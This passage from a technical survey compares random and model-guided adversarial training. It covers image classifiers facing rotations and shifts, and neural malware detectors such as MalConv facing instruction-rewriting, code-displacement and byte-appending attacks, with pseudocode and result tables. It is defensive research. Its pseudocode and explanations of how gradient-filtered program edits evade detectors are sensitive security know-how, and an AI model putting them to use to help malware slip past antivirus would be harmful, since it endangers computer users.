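Random augmentation helped far more here than random noise does against pixel attacks. It solved most of the problem on MNIST and more than half on CIFAR-10. Selecting transformations by loss added another 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, without using input gradients.

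The ImageNet result should be read with some caution. Random augmentation lowered natural accuracy on ImageNet by 10 points, while worst-of-10 training, which draws from the same set of transformations, did not lower it. Exposure to rotated images therefore can't fully explain the drop, and the random run may have had another problem that also lowered its robustness.

Training on a slightly larger set of transformations, with rotations of up to 40 degrees, raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61.7% for random augmentation and 71.2% for worst-of-10, with no extra computation. Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several random transformations of each test image and chose the final label by vote. Combined with worst-of-10 training, voting raised grid accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, but it multiplies the computation needed for each prediction.

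### Equal computation

Worst-of-10 training takes six times as much computation as random augmentation, and Engstrom and colleagues did not give random augmentation extra updates to make up the difference. Their comparison therefore leaves open whether selection is more efficient. Yang and colleagues come closer to answering this. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with the same range of transformations and tested it on a grid of the same size. They also tried training on transformations found by taking five gradient steps from a random start.

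Some of their runs add a penalty to the loss when the network's predictions for the original and altered images differ. They measure the difference with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The table's cost column is relative to an ordinary step on the same images and counts all passes equally.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Cost | Natural accuracy | Grid accuracy |
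|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1 | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| One random draw, with penalty | 2 | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | 6 | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Five gradient steps | 6 | 91.8% | 69.7% |
| Worst-of-10, with penalty | 7 | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Five gradient steps, with penalty | 7 | 89.8% | 78.9% |

A developer with limited computation should add the penalty before guidance. Training on random draws with the penalty produced more robust models than plain worst-of-10 training, with about a third of the computation. Adding guidance then gains another four or five points but takes three and a half times as much computation.

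Training longer on random draws probably wouldn't close the gap. For the methods without a penalty, Yang and colleagues also tried twice as many images per update and reported the better of the two results, so random augmentation stayed at 58.3% even with the option of twice the computation. Nobody in these studies tried six times as much computation. The penalised results may be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its grid accuracy on the test images, but a wide range of strengths beat training without the penalty.

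Using more draws improves accuracy only slightly. Going from ten to twenty raised grid accuracy with the KL penalty from 77.3% to 77.5%, while Yang and colleagues put the increase in training time at about threefold.

Yang and colleagues also proved that robustness to transformations like these need not reduce natural accuracy. If every permitted version of an image has the same correct label, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest natural loss. On SVHN, worst-of-10 training raised natural accuracy from 95.5% to 96.0%, while random augmentation lowered it to 94.0%.

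### A weak attack that trains well

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that gradient methods also seemed inadequate for finding training examples. The results of Yang and colleagues count against this. With the same amount of computation, training with five gradient steps came within 1.5 points of worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, and slightly outperformed it when both used the penalty. The same gradient search was nearly useless as a test, lowering the gradient-trained network's accuracy only from 91.8% to 89.9%, while the grid lowered it to 69.7%.

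The step sizes suggest a reason. Each step was 0.03 for the shifts and 0.3 for the angle. If these are pixels and degrees, and each step moves by the full amount, five steps turn the image by at most 1.5 degrees and shift it by at most 0.15 pixels. The search therefore finds a slightly harder transformation close to its random starting point. This is a poor way to find the worst rotation of one image, but training repeats the search from thousands of new random starts, so it can still cover the whole range of rotations and shifts. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

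The evidence for using the model to choose transformations is therefore stronger than the evidence against using the gradient. In training, selecting transformations by loss and taking a few gradient steps both beat purely random draws. A gradient search from a single start is clearly the wrong tool for attacks and for measuring robustness. Even the 775-point grid misses some failures. Using 7,500 points instead lowered the measured accuracy of a worst-of-10 network from 70.4% to 68.3%.

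### Carrying the search from epoch to epoch

Worst-of-10 training throws away what it learned about an image as soon as it has updated the weights. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, keep that information. Their tool, Sensei, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines its best candidates:

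```
for each training image:
    start with a set of random transformations
in each later epoch, for each image:
    make 10 new candidates, by changing one number in an old one
        or by combining parts of two old ones
    compute the loss of each candidate with the current weights
    train on the candidate with the highest loss
    keep the highest-loss candidates for the next epoch
```

An angle that was difficult in the last epoch is probably still difficult, so the search can improve over many epochs while using ten forward passes per image, the same number as worst-of-10. Gao and colleagues tested the search on 15 networks trained on traffic signs, clothing, faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10. The table gives average robust accuracy. The larger set of changes adds zoom, brightness and contrast to rotation, translation and shear (a sideways slant). Its averages leave out the two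 face networks.

| Training | Three kinds of change | Six kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| One random draw | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst-of-10 | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Sensei, 10 candidates | 79.9% | 66.0% |

Sensei beat worst-of-10 on every network, and its training time was about the same or shorter. On CIFAR-10, training averaged 158 minutes with Sensei and 192 with worst-of-10. These times exclude transforming the images, which ran in parallel on another processor.

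Sensei's efficiency is clearer with smaller populations. On one CIFAR-10 network, Sensei with five candidates reached 65.7% robust accuracy, compared with 64.9% for worst-of-10, and took less than half as long as it did with ten. On one traffic-sign network, three candidates roughly matched worst-of-10 (83.2% against 83.3%). Raising the population from 15 to 30 more than doubled the CIFAR-10 network's training time but improved its robust accuracy by only 0.7 points.

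A second version of the tool stops altering an image once it is easy, meaning that the loss on the image and its candidates is below 0.001, and starts again if the loss rises. Training took 25% less time on average than with worst-of-10, and robust accuracy was still about 3 points higher.

Gao and colleagues also selected candidates by neuron coverage, a measure from software testing of how many of a network's units an input activates. This worked almost as well as selecting by loss, with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 69.9% against 70.7%, but training took 50% longer. When the candidates were generated mattered more than how they were selected. When the researchers generated the same number of candidates against a finished network and then retrained it for five epochs on the hardest ones, CIFAR-10 robust accuracy was only 43.7%. Part of that gap may come from the short retraining, but fixed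 examples also don't adapt as training changes the network's weaknesses.

*Towards Building Robust DNN Applications* reports that genetic search also did better than two random methods in an industrial test on images of graphical user interfaces. The developers interviewed for that study wanted augmentation that would not slow training. *MaxUp* (2020) instead uses worst-of-several selection to improve natural accuracy, and raised the best ImageNet result without extra data from 85.5% to 85.8%.

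### More parameters and other transformations

Selection helped more in Sensei's tests when the attacker had six kinds of change instead of three, as the dimension argument would suggest. Attacks show a similar but smaller effect. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, a search that uses losses but no gradients. It divides the range of each parameter into thirds, measures the loss at the centre of each resulting box, and keeps dividing the boxes that could still contain the worst case. When the attacker could only rotate the image, GeoRobust and random search both lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy to 58%. When the attacker could also shift and scale it, GeoRobust lowered accuracy to 46% and random search to 49%.

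GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image with four parameters. It could not replace PGD for pixel attacks, because its worst-case number of iterations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Halving the permitted error multiplies this worst-case number by 8 with three parameters and by 16 with four.

Newer network designs remained vulnerable. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, the most robust was a large vision transformer, whose accuracy fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. The accuracy of Swin, another transformer, fell from 80.2% to 34.6%.

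*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) gives weaker support for guidance. Its training uses an image generator that changes the lighting or weather in a picture, controlled by eight numbers that can be drawn at random. Over seven tests on road signs and house numbers, average accuracy was 69.4% when training on the highest-loss draws, 68.5% when training on all the draws, and 64.2% with gradient search. For brighter house numbers, gradient search was 19 points behind training on the highest-loss draws, but for brighter road signs it was 14 points ahead.

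Selection may have gained so little for two reasons. First, the tests measured ordinary accuracy on altered photographs, without an attacker choosing the worst version. Second, the published algorithm keeps the set of draws with the highest total loss over a whole batch, so difficult draws for some images come with easy draws for others. Worst-of-10 training selects separately for each image.

Any search a developer uses has to cover the changes an attacker will make. PGD training against pixel changes raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 2.8% to 6.0%, and lowered it on MNIST from 26.0% to 1.2%. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to shifts unavoidably conflict in a simplified task, where one pixel is strong evidence for the label and many others are weak evidence. Small pixel changes can overwhelm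 the weak evidence, so a classifier robust to them should rely on the strong pixel. But a shift can move that pixel, so a classifier robust to shifts should ignore it.

Changes of viewpoint can also fool networks. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) used software to try to prove that no permitted change of camera position alters a benchmark network's answer. For a camera tilting up or down by at most 5 degrees, the proof succeeded for only 10% of the CIFAR-10 cases and 5% of the MNIST cases. The paper notes that even PGD-trained networks can be highly vulnerable.

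## Malware detectors trained with and without guidance

In 2023, Lucas and colleagues trained malware detectors on guided and unguided versions of the same program edits. Programs can't be edited in the small steps that make gradients useful for images, and the edits can't be reduced to a few numbers, such as an angle and two shifts. For two of the three kinds of edit, guidance consists mainly of deciding which random edits to keep, so the experiments isolate the effect of guidance more directly than most image studies do.

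### How the detector reads a file

MalConv, the detector in their main experiments, is a neural network that takes up to two megabytes of a Windows program as raw bytes. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) describes its design. MalConv replaces each byte with a list of eight numbers, called its embedding, which the network learned in training. It then divides the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each window. Each filter keeps only its strongest response anywhere in the file, and a final layer turns the 128 responses into a probability that the program is malicious. At most 128 of up to 4,195 windows therefore affect the output, and their position in the file makes no difference.

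An attacker can follow a gradient in the embedding because the loss changes smoothly with the eight numbers that represent each byte. But only 256 lists of eight numbers correspond to real bytes, so a small step along the gradient almost always produces a list that matches none of them. Inside the program's code, moving from there to the nearest real byte usually changes an instruction.

### Three kinds of edit

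In-place randomization (IPR) rewrites instructions without changing the size of the file. It can replace an instruction with an equivalent one, such as subtracting −24 instead of adding 24. It can also swap the roles of two registers (small storage locations in the processor), reorder instructions that don't depend on each other, or change the order in which a function saves and restores registers.

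Displacement (Disp) moves a block of instructions elsewhere in the file, leaving a jump and some filler in its place. For example, the filler may save a register, add a number to it and restore the old value. The filler can take a vast number of forms, so Disp gives an attacker much more freedom than IPR.

The third edit appends bytes to the file. It is called the Kreuk attack, after the lead author of the paper that introduced it. Because the appended bytes can have any value, the guided version can take repeated FGSM steps on their embeddings and replace each result with the byte whose embedding is nearest. The unguided version appends random bytes.

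### Guidance as a filter

IPR and Disp began as ways to randomise programs to protect them from other attacks. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Makeover*, turned them into attacks on detectors by adding a filter:

```
apply random edits to every function in the program
repeat until the detector is fooled or the iterations run out:
    for each function:
        g = gradient of the loss with respect to the function's embedding
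        choose a type of edit at random and generate candidate edits
        for each candidate:
            δ = the change it would make to the embedding
            keep the candidate if g · δ > 0, otherwise discard it
```

The test g · δ > 0 checks whether the edit moves the embedding in a direction that raises the loss, to first order. Some of Disp's filler instructions contain numbers that can take any value, and the guided attack also uses the gradient to set those bytes, choosing the values that best match it.

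The arithmetic of a linear score shows why a simple filter can be so effective. Suppose a program has n functions, and a random edit to each one shifts the detector's score by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. The filter removes the edits that help the detector and keeps the rest:

```
without the filter:   mean shift 0,        standard deviation  s√n
with the filter:      mean shift 0.4 s n
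```

The filtered shift averages four times the standard deviation of the random shift for 100 functions, and eight times for 400. Further iterations can increase the filtered shift, while further random edits only replace one random version of the program with another. MalConv is not linear, but this pattern is consistent with a result in *Malware Makeover*, where attacks succeeded more often, and in fewer iterations, on programs with more functions to modify.

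The same paper tested random edits as an attack. For each of 100 malicious files, Lucas and colleagues made 200 random variants with both IPR and Disp, letting Disp enlarge the file by 5%. On each of three detectors, at most four of the 100 files had a variant that evaded detection. With guidance, ten attempts per file, and the same 5% increase, Disp succeeded on every file for two of the detectors and on all but one for the third. Guided IPR succeeded on at most 52% of files.

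The filter can also work without gradients. In another version of the attack, Lucas and colleagues ran the detector after each attempted edit and kept the edit if the file looked more benign. With Disp, 92% of attempts against MalConv succeeded, but the attack took about 30 times as long. The gradient-based filter can screen many candidate edits to a function with one gradient, but the loss-based filter needs a new forward pass for each one.

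Appending bytes to malware produces a similar contrast. Suciu and colleagues added up to 10,000 random bytes to 400 malicious files and never fooled any of three versions of MalConv. When they chose the 10,000 bytes with a single gradient step, they fooled the version trained on 12.5 million files 71% of the time, a version trained on a smaller public dataset 33% of the time, and one trained on fewer than 9,000 files 1% of the time. They attribute the 1% rate to overfitting, which made a single gradient a poor guide.

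Random edits did better against commercial antivirus products, though still not as well as guided edits. In *Malware Makeover*, a median of 55 out of 68 products flagged a malicious file before editing, compared with about 43 after random edits and between 33 and 36 after guided ones. Some of these products presumably look for fixed byte patterns, which any rewriting can break.

### The training experiment

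For the training study, Lucas and colleagues used 278,316 Windows programs that first appeared in 2020, roughly half of them malicious. They counted a file as malicious if 40 or more antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did. After training on 80% of these files, MalConv caught 96.1% of the malware in the test set at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Further training used batches of four unaltered and four altered files, and the altered files included both malicious and benign programs. A full epoch had 55,000 batches, so it required 220,000 altered files. More than 140 worker processes on thirteen servers made these files in parallel, using the detector's latest weights. The original IPR attack averaged 4,424 seconds per file, and at that speed a single process would have taken about 31 years to make one epoch's files. Lucas and colleagues made training feasible by improving the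 code and limiting the search to ten iterations instead of 200.

They tested every detector on the same 100 malicious files, none of which had appeared in training. They attacked each file five times with guided edits, for up to 200 iterations. An attack succeeded if it pushed the file's score below that detector's threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate. Disp and Kreuk attacks could enlarge the file by up to 1%, 3% or 5%, and their success rates in the following table are averages over these three limits.

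| Edit used in training and in the attack | Attack success, original detector | After unguided training | After guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | 90% | 78% | 13% |
| Kreuk | 84% | 79% | 30% |
| IPR | 26% | 26% | 10–15% |

Disp training used up to five iterations and all three budgets, while Kreuk training used only the 1% budget. Unguided IPR training stopped after 25,000 batches because its examples took so long to make. The guided IPR range covers results from shorter and longer training.

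Unguided Disp training lowered the attack success rate by 12 percentage points, and guided training lowered it by 77. The unguided detector caught about 95% of unaltered malware and the guided one caught 94.8%, so the extra robustness from guidance did not come with a noticeably lower detection rate. The five-point gain from training with random appended bytes may be partly chance. Lucas and colleagues trained only one detector this way, and with only 100 test files, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about four points.

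Training on random appended bytes probably helps so little because they fail as an attack. A detector that already classifies nearly all such files correctly has a low loss on them, so its weights hardly change. Guided bytes produce a high loss until the detector stops relying on the features they imitate. Random Disp edits may have helped slightly because they introduce jumps and filler instructions that are rare in ordinary programs.

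Because the tests use the same kind of search as guided training, a detector could pass them by masking its gradients. The loss-based filter would be a natural check, but Lucas and colleagues don't report using it on the trained detectors. They did adapt a black-box attack that combines other edits, such as renaming or adding file sections. A detector trained on guided IPR, Disp and Kreuk examples still caught 49% of the files after this attack, compared with 23% for the original detector. This suggests at least some of the robustness is real, although some of those edits occasionally broke the program.

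The comparison between guided and unguided training also covers only MalConv. Lucas and colleagues repeated guided IPR and Disp training on another detector, AvastNet, and saw similar trends, but did not report any unguided training for it.

### Robustness for the same computation

Even allowing for the full 20% of extra time that guided Disp and Kreuk examples could take, guided training removed more than five times as many points of attack success per unit of time for Disp, and nine times as many for Kreuk:

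```
Disp:    (77 / 1.2) / 12  =  5.3
Kreuk:   (54 / 1.2) / 5   =  9.0
```

The Kreuk timing is somewhat surprising, since appending random bytes requires no passes through the network. But Kreuk examples take only one to five seconds, and handling the files may account for most of that time.

These ratios assume that robustness grows in proportion to training time, which it does not. A better test is whether guided training is still more effective with less computation. A guided Disp example with five iterations took 63 seconds, so an unguided one must have taken at least 52. A guided example with one iteration took 28 seconds, and training on such examples lowered Disp's success rate to 30%. Guided training therefore reduced Disp's success rate by 60 percentage points in about half the time that unguided training needed to reduce it by 12.

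Shorter guided training also protected detectors against attacks better than a full epoch of unguided training. After 10,000 batches of training on guided Disp examples, attacks succeeded 21% of the time on average, compared with 78% after a full unguided epoch. Even with each guided example taking 20% more time, the short run takes 22% as long as the full unguided epoch. It lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware to 89.8%, however, so a developer would probably train for longer.

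### The timing of instruction replacement

Lucas and colleagues report an even larger speed advantage for guided examples with IPR, where a guided example took 132 seconds to make and an unguided one took 478. They conclude that guided examples were nearly four times as fast to make. This is implausible as a like-for-like comparison, because guided IPR generates the same kinds of edits and then does extra work to evaluate them.

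The likely reason is that the two times come from different versions of the code. Before optimisation, guided IPR with the same five-iteration cap took 2,116 seconds, 4.4 times as long as the unguided figure. Lucas and colleagues then fixed some very slow cases and removed unnecessary calculations, which made guided IPR 16 times as fast. They don't state whether they measured the unguided time before or after these changes. If they measured it before, and the changes would have sped up both methods equally, an unguided example would take about 30 seconds with the improved code.

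The guided search may also save time because it can stop once it fools the detector, and because discarded edits leave less of the file to rewrite. But these savings would have to exceed the time that guidance adds, and they did not for Disp or Kreuk. Guided IPR could therefore take anywhere from about a quarter as long as unguided IPR to 4.4 times as long.

After 25,000 batches of unguided IPR training, 26% of IPR attacks succeeded, the same as before training. For guided training, Lucas and colleagues report average success rates of 15% after 10,000 batches and 10% after 55,000, but they show the result at 25,000 only in a plot. It probably lies between the two, which would make it 11 to 16 percentage points lower than with unguided training for the same number of batches. The guided averages cover detectors trained with one, three, five and ten iterations, while the unguided edits used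 up to five.

The published figures don't show whether guided training would still do better given equal time. If guided examples really take 4.4 times as long, guided training could complete only about 5,600 batches in the time unguided training takes to complete 25,000, and the first reported guided result is at 10,000. Guided training would probably still do better, because most of the gain came early in training.

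### How little guidance is enough

More iterations made Disp training much slower, but after the first few they had a much smaller effect on robustness. The third column in the table gives the average time per example multiplied by the 220,000 examples in an epoch.

| Cap on Disp iterations in training | Seconds per example | Processing time for one epoch | Success of 200-iteration Disp attacks |
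|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 71 days | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 115 days | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 160 days | 13% |
| 10 | 101 | 257 days | 9% |

The actual training used more than 140 workers and took one to ten days. The success rates appear to be averages over three points in training, since their mean is 17%, while the same four detectors averaged 14% at the end of the epoch. The best detector, trained with ten iterations for the full epoch, reduced Disp's success rate to 5%.

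Training with a single attack iteration gives most of the benefit, much as the first gradient step does in image training. This is partly because one iteration visits every function and tries many edits. In *Malware Makeover*, most successful Disp attacks needed only one iteration. Detectors trained with one iteration still resisted attacks of 200 iterations, so they showed no sign of the collapse that can ruin one-step training on images. The random choice of edits may prevent this collapse, because the training attack never takes a single predictable step.

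Longer searches made more of a difference for IPR. One iteration lowered its success from 26% to 18%, and ten lowered it to 7%. Repeated iterations combine the four kinds of instruction change within the same function, producing variants that a single iteration can't.

Training with a small budget also gave most of the protection. With three iterations, training only on Disp examples that grew by 1% left an average attack success of 20%, compared with 16% for training on all three budgets. In both cases, the test attacks could enlarge files by up to 5%. The small-budget detector caught slightly more unaltered malware, at 95.5% compared with 95.0%. A developer without the resources to train on the strongest attack can therefore use a smaller budget.

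### Protection against other attacks

An attacker can choose a different edit from the one the developer used in training. The following table shows results after a full epoch. The rows for guided IPR and guided Disp are averages over detectors trained with one to ten iterations.

| Training | Disp success | IPR success | Kreuk success | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
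| Unguided Disp | 78% | 28% | 80% | 95% |
| Guided Disp | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Guided IPR | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95.4% |
| Guided Kreuk, 1% budget | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three, guided | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Unguided Disp training gave almost no protection against IPR and Kreuk attacks, while guided Disp training protected against IPR nearly as well as IPR training did. Guided Disp training also helped against Kreuk attacks, but only when the search ran for several iterations. Kreuk attacks succeeded 79% of the time with one iteration and 55% with ten. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the later iterations matter because they optimise the inserted filler. Disp and Kreuk attacks both create blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector, so training on one may make the detector give such blocks less weight.

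Guided IPR training transferred weakly. IPR changes scattered instructions within the existing code and adds no blocks, so it barely exposes the detector to the kind of bytes that Disp and Kreuk insert.

Training on all three attacks produced the most balanced detector. It was more robust to Kreuk attacks than the detector trained only on them, even though Kreuk examples made up a third of its altered files. For Disp and IPR, specialised training with ten iterations did better, reaching 9% and 7%.

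Average success rates understate the danger from an attacker who picks the best available method. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues compared the most robust detector from each kind of training by its worst result. The strongest attack succeeded 94% of the time against the IPR-trained detector, 80% against the Kreuk-trained one and 71% against the Disp-trained one. Against the detector trained on all three, the strongest attack was Kreuk with a 5% budget, which succeeded 33% of the time. They estimate that making the examples for this detector took about 15 million seconds (173 days) of processor time, so they looked for guided changes that don't have to keep the program working.

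### The loss in detection

Detection of unaltered malware fell most at the start of adversarial training, then recovered much of the loss. With guided Disp examples, the average detection rate was 89.8% after 10,000 batches, 93.7% after 25,000 and 94.8% after 55,000. Training on all three attacks gave 83.8%, 89.1% and 91.2% at the same points. Most of the robustness to Disp had appeared by 10,000 batches, so the main reason to finish the epoch is to recover detection of unaltered malware.

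The fall in detection from 96.1% to 91.2% more than doubles the share of malware that gets through, from 3.9% to 8.8%. Whether the added robustness is worth this loss depends on how much malware uses the attack. If attackers use only Disp, training on all three attacks catches more malware overall once about 6% of malicious files carry Disp edits. The break-even share is under 2% for guided Disp training alone and about 8% for unguided Disp training, which loses roughly as much ordinary detection but gains much less robustness. These shares are rough because the 100 test files were small programs that the original detector had caught with high confidence.

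Guidance seriously harmed the detector when Kreuk budgets were large. When Lucas and colleagues trained on Kreuk examples with budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% instead of 1% alone, detection fell from 96% to 17%. Keeping false alarms at one in a thousand now required a threshold that most malware did not reach. Kreuk attacks succeeded 94% of the time, more often than against the original detector, but this is weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness because the detector also missed 83% of unaltered malware.

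MalConv's design may explain the collapse. Suciu and colleagues point out that because each filter keeps only its strongest response, enough appended bytes can displace the features of the original program. The final layer then receives little information about whether the program is malicious, but is still trained to produce the correct label. A similar problem arises with images when a strong attack changes what the picture shows. Lucas and colleagues did not test this explanation, and larger Disp budgets caused no comparable damage.

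Other defences may make large Kreuk budgets in training unnecessary. *Malware Makeover* found that zeroing every section without instructions before classification reduced the success of Kreuk attacks to below 15% in most cases. Zeroing had little effect on Disp, which adds working instructions, and an attacker might defeat it by making appended bytes look like code. Lucas and colleagues tried blanking a random quarter of the instruction bytes before classification, but this was a poor substitute for guided training. Disp success fell only from 86% to 65%, while detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 56%.

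## Guided malware training without working programs

Keeping the program working takes most of the time needed to make a guided malware example. The Kreuk attack may take up to 200 rounds of gradient steps but averages at most five seconds per file, while a single round of Disp takes 28 seconds. To save this time, Lucas and colleagues tried training a detector in 2023 on guided files that no longer run, since training, unlike an attack, needs only bytes and a correct label.

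### Greedy training

Their method, Greedy training, changes the bytes that matter most to the detector's current answer. It finds them with integrated gradients, a technique for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. An ordinary gradient gives the slope at the file itself, which can be almost flat when the detector is already certain. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight path from an empty file to the real one:

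```
importance of byte i  =  Σc (e_ic − p_c) · (average of ∂F/∂e_ic along the path)
```

F is the detector's output, e_ic is the c-th of the eight numbers in byte i's embedding, and p_c is the c-th number in the embedding of the padding that fills an empty file. The bytes' importances add up to the difference between the detector's outputs for the real file and the empty one.

Greedy training selects the most important bytes, up to 1% of the file, and uses FGSM on their embeddings to find the values that raise the loss most. It doesn't account for what those bytes do in the program, so the altered file almost certainly won't run and is outside the attacker's perturbation set. For this reason, Lucas and colleagues later classified the method as data augmentation, although the model guides every change.

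After a full epoch of Greedy training, attack success rates fell from the original detector's 90% to 67% for Disp, from 84% to 54% for Kreuk, and from 26% to 22% for IPR. Guided training on working programs did much better against the attack it used. Training on random Disp edits did worse than Greedy training against all three attacks, even though the Disp edits left the programs working and Greedy's guided changes broke them.

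Greedy training reduced detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 86%, at a 0.1% false positive rate. Random Disp edits had caused a much smaller loss. Lucas and colleagues suggest that detection fell because the altered files, which made up half of every batch, differ too much from real programs. Budgets of 3% and 5% lowered detection much further and made the attacks more successful.

### From scattered bytes to blocks

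In 2024 Lucas and colleagues introduced a revised method, GreedyBlock:

```
for one file in each batch:
    choose a number of blocks at random, from 1 to 5
    block length = budget × file size / number of blocks
    find the most important blocks, using integrated gradients
    fill them with random bytes
    repeat up to 10 times, stopping early if the detector is fooled:
        move the blocks' embeddings along the loss gradient
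        replace each result with the nearest real byte
    train on the altered file together with the rest of the batch
```

Grouping the changed bytes makes the training files more like Disp and Kreuk examples, which also contain long runs of misleading bytes. The grouping could matter a lot because MalConv reads a file in windows of 500 bytes. In a file of 500,000 bytes, a 1% budget allows 5,000 changes. Spreading them evenly changes five bytes per window, while grouping them into five blocks of 1,000 bytes lets each block fill at least one window completely, as an attacker's inserted bytes can.

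Lucas and colleagues also added dropout, which sets a random share of a network's values to zero at each training step. They applied it to the input and to the dense layers near the output to reduce the detector's reliance on a few bytes.

The other changes mainly protect ordinary detection. GreedyBlock alters one file per batch instead of half the batch, so the broken files have less influence on each weight update. Lucas and colleagues also tried budgets as low as 0.25% and trained for up to three epochs instead of one.

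### Eleven days instead of 173

The 2024 paper uses the same attacks and budgets as the 2023 tests and measures robustness as one minus the strongest attack's success rate. The table compares the most robust detectors from several kinds of training, with attack success at the 5% budget for Disp and Kreuk.

| Training | Robustness | IPR | Disp | Kreuk | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
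| Original detector | 0.01 | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Greedy | 0.21 | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 2.3 days |
| All three attacks, guided | 0.67 | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 0.83 | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 10.8 days |

GreedyBlock beat the best earlier detector on every measure, with no visible loss of ordinary detection. The Greedy row slightly understates Greedy's performance, because its figures match the 2023 results after 10,000 batches, and detection had recovered to 86% by the end of the epoch.

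The paper's title describes training robust detectors "in Hours, not Months". The best one took 258 hours, or nearly 11 days, while some of the other GreedyBlock detectors took less than 28 hours. Training tends to slow down as the detector becomes harder to fool, because the search for misleading bytes takes longer.

Training on all three attacks took 14,960,000 seconds, 16 times as long as training with GreedyBlock, but that total adds up the time of many worker processes. If 140 workers shared the load evenly, they would finish in about 30 hours. A developer with thirteen servers could therefore train the older kind of detector sooner, but GreedyBlock needs only one server. The factor of 16 is approximate because the GreedyBlock figure is the elapsed time of a single process, which may use several processor cores at once, and the older figure leaves out the weight updates.

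GreedyBlock also worked on AvastNet, the second detector, though training took 37 days. The paper gives the trained detector's robustness as 0.88 in a table and 0.71 in the text. Both figures are far above the 0.01 for an AvastNet detector trained on guided Disp examples, and Kreuk attacks defeated that detector almost every time. Lucas and colleagues did not train AvastNet on all three attacks together, so this comparison omits the strongest competitor.

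### What produced the gain

GreedyBlock differs from Greedy training in many ways, so the improvement could have several causes. Lucas and colleagues trained detectors with every combination of five budgets, five input dropout rates and five dense-layer dropout rates, including zero for each setting. They saved each of the 125 detectors after one, two and three epochs, which gave 375 detectors in total.

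Detectors trained with a zero budget, meaning no altered files, had low robustness, so dropout and extra epochs alone can't explain the result. High input dropout tended to reduce robustness. This is some evidence against the idea that hiding bytes at random makes a detector use more of the file, although low dropout rates may still help.

The sweep did not vary the block structure, the share of altered files or the guidance itself. Lucas and colleagues report no control with random bytes in the same blocks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chosen byte values from the effect of overwriting large parts of the file. Such a control would have been easy to run. GreedyBlock already fills the blocks with random bytes before it optimises them, so setting the number of gradient rounds to zero would leave them random.

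The earlier Kreuk experiment suggests that the byte values matter, since training on optimised bytes worked far better than training on random ones. But appended bytes leave the original program in place. GreedyBlock overwrites the parts that most influence the detector, which could raise the loss even if the new bytes are random, and could train the detector to rely on other evidence. A full test would need a second control, with optimised bytes in randomly placed blocks, because GreedyBlock uses the model to choose both where to write and what to write.

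The size of the gain is also somewhat uncertain. Lucas and colleagues picked the best of 375 detectors using the same 100 malicious files on which they report its robustness. With 100 files, a success rate of 17% has a standard error of nearly four points, and choosing the best of many noisy results favours lucky ones. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole 16-point lead over the earlier detector, but new files would give a fairer estimate. The settings also matter a lot, since about a third of the 375 detectors caught less than 80% of unaltered malware.

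Gradient masking is another possible concern, because both the training and the main tests use gradients. Lucas and colleagues tried changing only the one to five most important bytes of a file. None of 214 attempts fooled the GreedyBlock detector, but this was a weak test because only one fooled the original detector. They report no gradient-free attack on the trained detectors.

Training is now so much faster that testing takes longer. Lucas and colleagues estimated that the earlier tests took about 1.5 million seconds per detector, more than GreedyBlock took to train its best detector, and attacking all 375 detectors took several months. They found that a linear formula could predict robustness from quicker measurements, such as the size of the input gradients and the success of Kreuk attacks. In one trial, they fitted the formula to 49 detectors and used it to rank 197 others. The correlation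 between predicted and measured robustness was 0.91, and attacking only the top tenth of the ranking almost always found the most robust detector.

### Unrealistic examples against realistic attacks

Malware researchers had previously trained detectors on altered inputs without building the corresponding programs. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied adversarial training to detectors that represent each program as a list of yes-or-no features. Altering such a list is quick, but the result may not correspond to any program an attacker could make.

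In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) used three tasks to test whether this matters. For text, the unrealistic training examples contained misspelled words and the realistic ones synonyms. For botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic examples came from ordinary PGD, while the realistic attack kept related measurements consistent. For Windows malware, they compared PGD on a file's features with AIMED, a genetic search that edits the program and checks that it still works. The table gives robust accuracy under realistic attacks.

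| Task | No adversarial training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
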